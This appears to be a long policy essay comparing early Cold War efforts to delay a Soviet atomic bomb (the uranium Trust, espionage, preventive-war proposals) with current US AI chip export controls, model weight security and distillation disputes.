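They mattered if 100 tons was enough to start with. The Bitterfeld calcium shipments implied a rate at which the Soviet Union could have processed Groves's minimum stock in under two months if it had the ore, but American analysts doubted that it did.

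The analysts were partly right, since the shortage of uranium did slow the Soviet project, as Gordin notes. The Trust failed to prevent a Soviet bomb but probably delayed it. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because ruined industry was also slowing the Soviets, and they could not have built the reactors any sooner with more ore.

The Trust may also have made the United States overconfident, since Groves relied partly on its success when he forecast that a Soviet bomb was many years away. The analysts who explained away the calcium shipments made a similar mistake. A government that has worked hard to deny a rival uranium or chips has a reason to discount signs that the rival is getting them anyway.

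### Who makes AI chips

Making an advanced AI chip takes several companies in several countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs the H200, a processor for training and running AI models. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures it in Taiwan. Chipmakers depend on toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML makes scanners, which print tiny patterns onto silicon wafers.

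The United States can therefore stop a rival from buying the chips, and it can try to stop the rival from buying the machines that make them. It needs other governments' help to block the machines, much as the Trust needed help from Belgium and Brazil.

One reason to expect a chokepoint in chips to last longer than the one in uranium is that a country without ore can find a new deposit, while a country without advanced chips has to master a long series of difficult industrial processes. That makes chips more like the reactors and enrichment plants of the 1940s than like ore. Groves thought those plants were the real secret of the bomb, and the Soviet Union reproduced enough of them in four years. But while a plutonium reactor only had to work, a rival's chips have to compete with American ones that improve with each generation.

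### What the United States allows China to buy

A year after the first chip restrictions of October 2022, the United States tightened them to cover chips that companies such as Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the requirement.

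President Trump then partly relaxed the controls. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, while Blackwell chips, one generation newer, stayed off limits. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions for the sales, including that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers and that an independent party in the United States had to test the chips. H200s that entered the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

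Reuters reports, based on licensing data released by a House committee, that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August, China admitted the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was allowed up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

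By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster points out, so these chips had already cleared American export controls. The Chinese government was keeping them out of the mainland because it wanted to depend less on American technology.

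Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. As of early December 2026, US policy still allows H200 sales to China, but Nvidia is not shipping any.

### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies have obtained far more American computing power in other ways. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips rented in foreign data centres supply 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The smuggling figure must be rough because smugglers don't disclose their sales. If both figures are about right, nearly half of China's AI computing power comes from American technology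 that the chip controls were supposed to keep from China.

The rule on foreign data centres that took effect on 19 November covers rented computing power. It requires a licence above 12 million units of "total processing performance", whether from one data centre or several linked ones. That is the maximum output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide more than that to a Chinese company have 90 days to get a licence or drop the customer. The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass them on.

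An exemption covers the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. Alibaba and ByteDance rent chips in Malaysia for commercial work but also build advanced models, so officials will have to work out which chips are used for which purpose. The rule may also end up in court. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department now maintains its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, although companies had reason for years to think they were legal.

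Smuggling is harder to stop. For years Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of it. On 3 December 2026 he told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. That March, prosecutors had charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Their indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought at least $510 million worth of servers, sent them to China, and showed an American officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. The United States had only eight such officers worldwide in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026.

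Congress may soon go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was necessary agreed to put three bills into the annual defence package:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at Blackwell's level to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
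- The Match Act would restrict the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls on foreign companies directly.

None of them is law yet, though Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century.

### Amodei's comparison with North Korea

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, attacked the H200 decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said in an interview, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also said the United States was "many years ahead of China" in its ability to make chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors, but Nvidia,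 whose sales Amodei was criticising, is a major investor in Anthropic.

Nvidia and the government defended the sales with arguments about who will dominate the chip market. Huang had argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, said in January that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Neither argument addresses Amodei's concern, which was how much the chips would help Chinese laboratories.

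Amodei's comparison is too strong as a description of the sale. A warhead is already a weapon when it arrives, but a company that buys H200s still has to train a model with them, and may well use them for something else, such as recommending videos. China also has capable models and chips of its own. A closer nuclear parallel would be selling enrichment equipment to a country that already has some. Governments do restrict such sales, so the milder comparison can still support a ban. How strongly it supports one depends on how much difference the chips would make, which depends partly on how many are sold.

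### How many chips a rival needs

Suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly what an H200 can do at the precision often used for training. In practice a training run achieves only part of that speed, say 35%. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so in that time one chip performs:

10^15 × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3 × 10^21 operations.

A large training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would then need about 165,000 chips for 100 days. A company with 10,000 H200s would need about four and a half years for the same run. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could support three such runs at once.

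Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. If their methods improve threefold each year, the number of chips falls quickly:

| Years later | Chips needed for the same result in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 165,000 |
| 1 | 55,000 |
| 2 | 18,000 |
| 3 | 6,100 |
| 4 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 680 |

By the fifth year a company could train the model with fewer than the 750 chips that the new American rule lets it rent without a licence. The threefold rate is an assumption, and progress could be slower. But with any steady improvement, a company will eventually be able to train a model that was once the most advanced without exceeding a fixed chip limit.

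This problem is much smaller for nuclear material. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, notes that nuclear inspectors work with fixed "significant quantities", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A cleverer design may need somewhat less, but the amount a given design needs stays the same. Kamel argues that the amount of computing power that counts as significant will always be changing, so export controls may soon become outdated.

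That conclusion is too general, because better methods also help the leader. After two years, a company that still has 165,000 chips can do the equivalent of nine of the original runs, while its rival with 18,000 can do only one. Chip controls can therefore keep a rival behind the best models for as long as the gap in chips lasts, but they cannot permanently stop it from gaining a particular dangerous skill. Governments would have to keep lowering their limits, or use the delay to prepare for the rival to gain that skill.

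By the same arithmetic, at threefold improvement a year, a country with one-sixteenth of the computing power should be roughly two and a half years behind. One-sixteenth is the 80,000 Hours figure for China, but the same article puts the best Chinese models only about six months behind. The calculation is crude, since total computing power is not the same as the computing power used in the largest training runs. But the difference between the two delays is large enough to suggest that Chinese developers make up much of the shortfall in other ways, such as concentrating their chips on a few models and learning from American ones.

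### Detection, reuse and civilian demand

Hatz cites researchers, including O'Keefe and Sastry et al., who would govern chips much as the nuclear regime governs fissile material. Chips are easier to control than uranium was in some ways and much harder in others.

A single chip is easy to hide, as the dummy servers suggest, but it can transmit its location, unlike a ton of ore. Nvidia has built software that indicates which country its chips are operating in. It opposed making such tracking compulsory, and an industry group it belongs to called the idea untested and possibly infeasible. At the end of November 2026, however, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to adopt the software. This requirement covers cooperative owners but is less certain to work against smugglers, who have a strong incentive to disable the software.

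Models may also carry traces of the chips that trained them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. These patterns suggest that the developers used Blackwell chips. Like the radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, this evidence comes too late to prevent the activity it points to. It also doesn't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

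A bomb uses up its fissile material, but a developer can use the same chip to train many models and run them for customers, so a smuggled chip stays useful for years. Still, chips lose much of their value as better ones appear, while plutonium remains usable in bombs for thousands of years. A country that wants to stay near the front in AI has to keep obtaining new chips, so chip controls can recover from early leaks. The Trust could not, because once the Soviet Union had enough uranium for its first reactors, cutting off supply could no longer stop it from getting a first bomb.

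The greatest difference is civilian demand. The Trust could buy most of the uranium on the market because few people wanted it for anything else, and the mining company gained a reliable customer. The United States tries to keep chips from China by telling companies not to sell them, rather than by buying the chips itself. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter was more than three times everything Groves deposited for the Trust, after adjusting for inflation, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Companies with this much to lose will lobby against the controls, and smugglers can charge a high price for getting around them. Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat an earlier bill of his.

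### Whether denial made rivals find substitutes

Opponents of chip controls argue that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. A former congressman makes this case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, which they could sell free of those rules. He sees the same thing happening with chips and notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

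The growth is substantial, but the number of chips does not measure their quality. The column argues against the three bills and does not establish how much of the growth the American controls caused. China wanted to make its own advanced chips well before 2022. The controls surely gave its companies more customers and a stronger reason to hurry, but some of the growth would have happened anyway.

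The H200s in Hong Kong provide a partial test of whether American export controls were driving China's effort to replace American chips. If Chinese companies were turning to domestic chips only because they couldn't get American ones, they should have bought H200s in large numbers once Washington allowed it. The companies did want the H200s, but their government held most of the chips back. By 2026, China's effort no longer depended on the US withholding chips, if it ever had. This weakens the case that selling more chips would keep China dependent on American technology. The original controls may still have done harm by convincing Beijing that American supply was unreliable.

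Stalin would probably have wanted his own uranium even if the Trust had not existed, since no government would plan to build a bomb with ore from its main rival. But being denied the best ore forced the Soviet Union to search more widely and accept higher costs. Finding other sources took effort, but it did not require the Soviets to invent anything as complex as a modern chip factory.

For that reason the Match Act may matter more in the long run than any limit on the chips themselves. If China cannot buy the best chipmaking tools, it has to develop those as well before it can fully replace Nvidia. The Trust never had a comparable way to slow Soviet mining. The current version of the bill would let foreign toolmakers keep servicing restricted machines in China if they get American permission, while an earlier draft would have banned such servicing. How freely officials grant permission will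 affect how quickly China can expand its own production.

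## Keeping knowledge secret: spying and copying

Ore and chips have to be shipped, but a spy can copy a secret without removing anything. Building an atomic bomb also took several kinds of knowledge, and a country could have some without the rest. It first had to know that a bomb was possible. Its physicists needed the science, such as how many neutrons a splitting nucleus releases. Its engineers needed a design, meaning the arrangement of parts that makes the material explode instead of fizzling. Its workers needed practical skill, since nobody can learn to purify uranium or run a reactor from even a perfect drawing. The Soviet Union worked out much of the science itself and stole the design, but it spent most of the four years after Hiroshima learning to make the materials.

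### Proof that a bomb was possible

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts the fact that a bomb could be built among the most important secrets. Governments did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades. A government that gave up halfway would lose everything it had spent, and that risk was a reason not to start. Most of that risk disappears once another country has succeeded. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed everyone that a bomb could be built, and two weeks later Stalin made it the Soviet state's highest priority.

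Soviet leaders had good evidence that a bomb was possible long before Hiroshima, although the timing fits Ord's argument. In autumn 1941 John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, passed on the findings of the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists who had concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium could make a bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that Soviet leaders did not act on the findings because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Kurchatov did not see the report until about a year later. As late as May 1945, he and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people for his laboratory, although Soviet agents were following the American project closely and would soon report that a test was due in July.

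Stalin probably learned less from Hiroshima about whether a bomb was possible than about how destructive it was and how the Americans might use it. Holloway thinks the attack took Stalin by surprise. A rival can have proof for years that a weapon is possible and still wait for a political reason to act on it.

Secrecy can also reveal what it is meant to hide. Ord notes that Soviet scientists realised the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists began to disappear from the journals.

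### The published science and the Smyth Report

The Soviet Union had strong physicists before the war. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, but the German invasion kept them from publishing the result. They had built on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain. French physicists had also published their work on the chain reaction, and Americans had published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. But publishing a finding didn't guarantee that a rival would see why it mattered. Soviet physicists overlooked the neptunium article for three years, until stolen documents drew their attention to plutonium.

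On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had commissioned the Smyth Report because he expected thousands of scientists to go home and talk. A published account would set a clear limit on what they could say. They could discuss whatever was in the report, and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed the rest. The report described how to separate uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, but left out the design of the plutonium bomb.

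Ord thinks the report was of little use to the Soviets, who already knew much of it from spies and could mainly use it as confirmation. The one exception he gives is a sentence in the first edition about reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and suppress the reaction. Censors removed the sentence from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence, noticed the omission, and realised that the problem was important.

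Gordin rates the report more highly, as a checklist of problems and a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers drafted into the Soviet project. He is probably right, because few people in the project could see the stolen documents. Kurchatov had to hide where his information came from, but he could give the report to anyone because it was published.

### What the spies supplied

Ord's list of the main Soviet sources includes these deliveries:

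| When | Source | Information |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross | A summary of the MAUD report |
| March 1943 | Probably Klaus Fuchs | A reactor can run on unenriched uranium, and it makes plutonium, which can fuel a bomb |
| October 1944 | Theodore Hall | A description of the plutonium bomb and of ways to purify plutonium |
| September 1945 | David Greenglass | Details of the bomb's shaped explosives and of the device that starts the chain reaction |
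| October 1945 | Klaus Fuchs | A very detailed account of the plutonium bomb |

Fuchs was a German physicist who had fled to Britain and came to Los Alamos with the British mission in August 1944. Hall was a young American physicist at Los Alamos, and Greenglass was a machinist there. According to Ord, the Soviets first learned of the bomb's basic method in March 1945, so Hall's report may have taken months to reach the scientists who could use it.

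The method mattered because plutonium from a reactor can't be used in the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, and their neutrons would set off the reaction before the pieces had fully come together. The Americans solved this with implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Holloway says the problem was entirely new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to measure.

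According to the US Energy Department's history, American officials dismissed several employees suspected of passing on secrets but missed Fuchs. Money played little part in recruiting the physicists. The Soviet Union was an ally at the time, and Ord reports that its recruiters did better by appealing to the "good of the world". Some of the spies were disgusted by offers of payment.

Khariton, who later led the Soviet weapons laboratory, told The Independent that his team had been working on its own design. But relations with the Americans were getting worse, and the stolen design had already passed a test. "We should first build a bomb we already knew would work," he recalled.

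### German specialists and Soviet industry

The Soviet Union also brought in people with practical skill. According to Holloway, about 200 German specialists worked on parts of the nuclear project. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, concludes that the Soviets could have built a bomb without them but built it faster with their help, especially in uranium enrichment.

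Most of that help came too late for the first bomb, which used plutonium. Soviet plants did not produce any highly enriched uranium until 1951. Nikolaus Riehl's work was the main exception. He had made uranium metal for the German project, and in the Soviet Union he helped set up a plant that made it for the reactors. After the 1949 test he became the only German to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labour.

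Looking for German knowledge also took Soviet scientists away from their own work. Oleynikov cites an estimate that close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany in 1945, when the Moscow laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. He thinks the laboratory's work must have almost stopped for two months. At one Berlin institute, the scientists captured the complete archive of the German project and found that their own work was ahead in some areas.

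Spies had supplied the Soviet Union with a design by October 1945, but turning it into a bomb took a large industry. By Holloway's figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project in some way by 1951. Over 300,000 of them looked for uranium or mined it, 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 staffed the laboratories and plants. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* also describes hundreds of research institutes, design bureaus and factories.

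### How much time spying saved

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project usually fall between one and two years. Ord takes the two-year figure from the historian Richard Rhodes, who bases it mainly on the Soviets learning of the plutonium route in March 1943 rather than in August 1945. The Federation of American Scientists also gives about two years, "according to some estimates". In his book on the Soviet bomb, Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb, which implies a saving of roughly two to three years.

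Gordin doubts that spying saved any time. Soviet scientists feared that the documents might contain deliberate errors, so they checked and adapted everything in them. But he accepts that the documents removed a great deal of uncertainty. Kurchatov wrote to the Soviet official Mikhail Pervukhin that they had provided "very important guidelines for our research" (quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995).

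Kurchatov also used the documents to check his colleagues' work. According to stories that later circulated in the Soviet project, he would compare a physicist's new formula with the papers in his safe, announce that it was wrong, and send the physicist away to try again. Holloway says that Kurchatov's reputation for scientific intuition owed a good deal to espionage. When he used the documents this way, his staff still had to do the calculations, so they saved work only by avoiding wrong turns, which nobody can count.

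People who took part had reasons to exaggerate the role of either the spies or the physicists. *The Khariton version*, by Khariton and Smirnov, rejects claims by former intelligence officers that spies, not physicists, produced the bomb. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reports that Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior official of Russia's foreign intelligence service, also gave the physicists most of the credit. His testimony is worth more than Khariton and Smirnov's on this point because his own service stood to gain from the opposite claim.

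Rhodes's argument from plutonium probably overstates the gain. The 29 months between March 1943 and August 1945 could help the Soviet project only if it was able to use them, and it did not make its first kilogram of uranium metal until autumn 1944. The copied design cannot have saved much time by itself either, unless the Soviets would have finished their own design only after they had the plutonium. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, but the test slipped to 1949, largely because of trouble making plutonium, including a shutdown of about a year at the first production reactor.

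Without spies, however, the Soviet designers would have discovered the problem of stray neutrons only after making some plutonium in a reactor, and their first experimental reactor started up in December 1946. If they had found the problem in mid-1947 and then needed two or three years to develop implosion, they would have had a design between mid-1949 and mid-1950. On those assumptions, the stolen design saved a year at most. Information about reactors and plutonium production must also have saved some time, so one to two years is a reasonable estimate of the total, though the evidence doesn't rule out a smaller saving.

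### Cutting off Britain

Britain was a partner in the wartime work, so the United States had to decide whether to keep sharing bomb information with it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the British began the first concerted bomb programme, paused it because the war left too few resources, and moved their experts into the Manhattan Project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then barred American officials from sharing bomb information with other countries, including Britain. By then the British had restarted their own project, and they tested a bomb in 1952.

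The law could not take back what British scientists had learned at Los Alamos. One of them, Fuchs, had passed American knowledge to the Soviet Union, and he also brought it to Britain, where he worked on nuclear research until he confessed in 1950.

Britain tested its bomb three years after the Soviet Union did, although many British scientists had seen the American work first-hand. This was most likely because Stalin put far more people and money into his project. France, which had a much smaller part in the wartime effort, did not test a bomb until 1960. The French delay is consistent with knowledge having helped Britain, but the two countries differed in other ways too.

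The Act probably delayed the British, who had to build for themselves what American companies had already built. No one can say how long the delay lasted, and it is hard to see what the United States gained from it, since it had little to fear from a British bomb. Anyone who proposes withholding AI know-how from allies should be able to explain what the delay would achieve.

### Papers and people in AI

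When an AI company sells a product, it shows that what the product does is possible, and it can keep that secret only by not releasing the product. Much of the science is also public. Zaidi and Dafoe list this among the differences from early nuclear technology, because researchers in many countries already share AI knowledge. The companies' secrets are mostly the design, including the training recipe and the choice of data, and the practical skill of people who know which approaches have failed.

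Those people can change employers. In *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, Rehman (2025) warns that Chinese technology companies are recruiting AI experts in Silicon Valley, and he favours banning US citizens from working for Chinese AI companies. His evidence is the pattern of recruitment, which is weaker than a record of what particular recruits took with them.

Rehman also describes how a policy of this kind can go wrong. In 1955 the United States expelled Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist it had falsely accused of espionage, and he later founded China's missile programme. Rehman cites estimates that Chinese universities produce about half of the world's top AI researchers and American universities about 18 per cent. An American company that turned away everyone with ties to China would therefore lose many of the people it most needs.

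The Soviet Union protected what its German specialists knew by letting it go out of date before they left. According to the National Security Archive, most could not leave until 1954 or 1955, after a few years in routine factory jobs. AI methods change so quickly that a much shorter break between employers might have a similar effect. A break would do less to protect general skills, such as judging which experiments are worth running.

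Employees can also take documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly involved with technology companies in China. Like the reactor papers that Soviet agents collected, such files can save a rival mistakes, but the rival still has to obtain the chips and build the data centre.

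### Stolen weights and distillation

A thief who has a model's weights can use them without building anything comparable to the Soviet nuclear industry. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would be a file of about 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight of them can hold the whole model. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a company with 10,000 H200s would need more than four years for a large training run, but it could run more than a thousand copies of the stolen model straight away.

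Someone who steals a model's weights does not learn from them how to make the next model. The developer will keep improving its own model, and the stolen one will fall behind unless the thief has the researchers and chips to develop it further. This hardly matters to someone who wants a particular dangerous skill that the model already has.

Weights are easier to guard than ideas in one respect. Fuchs could carry much of what he knew in his head, but 1,000 gigabytes of weights have to leave over a network or on a device, and a company can monitor both. But a thief in another country might steal them without recruiting an insider.

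AI companies describe their security by the kind of attacker it should stop. In May 2025 Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 under a standard called AI Safety Level 3, which aims to stop most attackers, but not the best-equipped state programmes, from stealing the model's weights. Google DeepMind's safety framework from the same year refers to a five-level scale devised at RAND, whose highest level should withstand priority operations by the most capable states. These levels are targets, and a company may miss one without knowing it. Los Alamos also aimed for a high level of security, but while Fuchs and Hall worked there, its managers did not know they were spies.

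Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, copies some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights. Kurchatov's use of American results as an answer key was a little like this, but he needed spies to get them, while AI companies sell their models' answers to customers. A developer using distillation still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start with.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure, and Anthropic competes with all three. Even if the accusation is true, it is hard to tell how much distillation helped the companies, just as it is hard to tell how much Fuchs helped the Soviets, because both had able researchers of their own.

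### Security, safety work and the cost of secrecy

Ord uses the example of the Soviet spies to argue that AI safety research has to go on alongside the rest of AI development. Some people have suggested making AI more powerful first and working on safety and control just before it reaches general intelligence. Ord argues that, even with security as strict as that of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time left for safety.

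The conclusion is sensible, but a leaked idea puts a rival close behind only if the rival can use it. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's detailed account almost four years before its first nuclear test. An AI company with a leaked training recipe may also have to wait for chips. Ord's argument is about ideas, but it works better for model weights, because their theft can wipe out a developer's lead at once.

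If leaks shorten the time available for safety work, that is also a reason to improve security, even for someone who doesn't care which company or country is ahead. But the leader would have to use the extra time for safety work, and could just as easily use it to build a more powerful model.

Zaidi and Dafoe worry more about what secrecy does to the people who practise it. During the war Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard believed that the Soviet Union could build a bomb fairly quickly, but secrecy rules stifled them, and Groves's much longer estimate prevailed. Secrecy also hampered military planners, who in January 1946 drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities with 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy may have deepened distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union, but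 they acknowledge that secret talks can sometimes help rivals cooperate.

Strict protection for weights need not do this kind of damage. The planners of 1946 needed to know how many bombs there were, but they could do without the blueprints. Similarly, officials and outside testers can judge an AI model's risks if they know what it can do and how well its developer guards it, and they can learn this without taking the weights away. But a company may cite security to withhold that information too, as Groves did when he answered critics by pointing to what they were not allowed to know.

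Keeping research secret has greater drawbacks. A company has to divide its staff into groups that cannot talk freely with each other, and outsiders cannot check the work for mistakes. If the secret is a way to make models safer, rivals who don't learn it may keep building less safe ones.

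## Calls to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb

Buying up ore and guarding secrets could only delay a Soviet bomb. While the United States still had its monopoly, a few people wanted to prevent one altogether, by force or the threat of force. Later accounts often run their proposals together, although they asked very different things of the Soviet Union:

- An ultimatum would have told it to accept international inspection and control of atomic energy, or face war.
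- A strike on nuclear plants would have destroyed its ability to make bombs, without an attempt to conquer the country.
- A general preventive war would have attacked the country as a whole, whatever it was willing to agree to.

A country starts a preventive war because it expects to be worse off if it fights later, and a pre-emptive war because it believes it is about to be attacked. The proposals of the 1940s were preventive, though some writers call them pre-emptive. The people who made them were worried about what the Soviet Union would do once it had the bomb, which was still years away.

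### Groves, Churchill and von Neumann

General Groves argued for striking nuclear plants in an early 1946 memorandum about what atomic weapons meant for the army. He wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country make or own atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally that Americans trusted completely. If any other country started to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat.

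Groves said a realistic country would attack a rival that started producing atomic weapons, and he proposed no terms to offer the rival first. But he did not ask Truman to order anything, and he had little reason to hurry, since he thought a Soviet bomb was probably about twenty years away.

Of these ideas, Groves's is the closest to a current proposal about AI, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" by Hendrycks and colleagues, which also relies on stopping a rival's project before it succeeds. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten each other, whereas Groves was writing about something only the United States could do. Their proposal also includes sabotage by hacking, which need not kill anyone.

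Winston Churchill, who led the opposition in Britain, argued publicly that Western governments would get a better settlement if they presented their demands while they alone had the bomb. In private, he wanted to tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or have their cities razed, according to Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London. Churchill thought war would become certain once the Soviet Union had the bomb, but he demanded only territory, so the Soviets could have given in and kept building one.

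Churchill later came to think that the hydrogen bomb, rather than the atomic bomb, was the real break with the past. He told Parliament in March 1955 that the atomic bomb "did not carry us outside the scope of human control" (quoted in The Spectator, 1996).

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, is the best-known advocate of a general preventive war. He believed that Soviet spies had stolen much of the design, that the Soviet Union would soon have its own bomb, and that war would then be inevitable. He concluded that the United States should attack first, whatever concessions the Soviet Union offered.

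Von Neumann's most famous remark was, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* traces it through two later books to "Passing of a Great Mind", an article by Clay Blair that Life magazine published after von Neumann's death. Von Neumann therefore had no chance to correct it. Writers usually date the remark to 1950, which would put it after the first Soviet test. It is reasonable evidence of his attitude, but it doesn't reliably show what he advised while only the United States had the bomb.

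### Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell left a much fuller record. His first known comment on the bomb, *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945), appeared in a Glasgow newspaper twelve days after the attack on Hiroshima. Over the next three years he published more than a dozen statements about war and the Soviet Union. They shocked many readers because he was famous for opposing the First World War. But he had never held that all wars were wrong, and he had supported the war against Hitler.

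Russell believed that only a world government with overwhelming armed force could prevent another great war, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to such a government. He thought time was short. In October 1947 the news agency N.Z.P.A. reported a lecture in Amsterdam in which he described a war fought after the Soviet Union had a stock of atomic bombs. Soviet troops would occupy western continental Europe and American troops would occupy Britain. The Americans would then bomb the Continent while the Soviets bombed Britain.

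His demand changed over time. In 1945 he wanted the Soviet Union to join a confederation led by the United States, and after the Baruch Plan he mainly wanted it to accept international control of atomic energy. His expectations changed too, as the quotations collected by Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, show:

| Date | Occasion | What Russell proposed | Whether he expected the Soviets to give way |
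|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 1945 | Article in Cavalcade | Invite them to join a confederation, and go to war if they still refused after time to reflect | He did not say |
| 28 November 1945 | Speech in the House of Lords | Put the case for international control to them, without a threat | Yes |
| Late 1947 | Speech on international government | Insist on control of atomic energy "to the point of going to war" | "Highly probable" |
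| 3 December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | Form an alliance and tell them to join it or face war | He was inclined to think so |
| 6 March 1948 | Article in The New Leader | Threaten war | He offered "no opinion" |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist | Threaten war | No |
| 1 June 1948 | Article in a Swedish newspaper | Invite them to join an alliance with inspectors, and strengthen Western defences | Refusal was "all too likely" |
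| 20 November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School, London | Strengthen the Western alliance | He thought they might see that they could not win a war |

In the first of the 1947 speeches, Russell said that if the issue came to a head "in the next year or two", only one side would have atomic bombs. The Soviet test came about 21 months after the speech, so his forecast was better than the CIA's in 1948.

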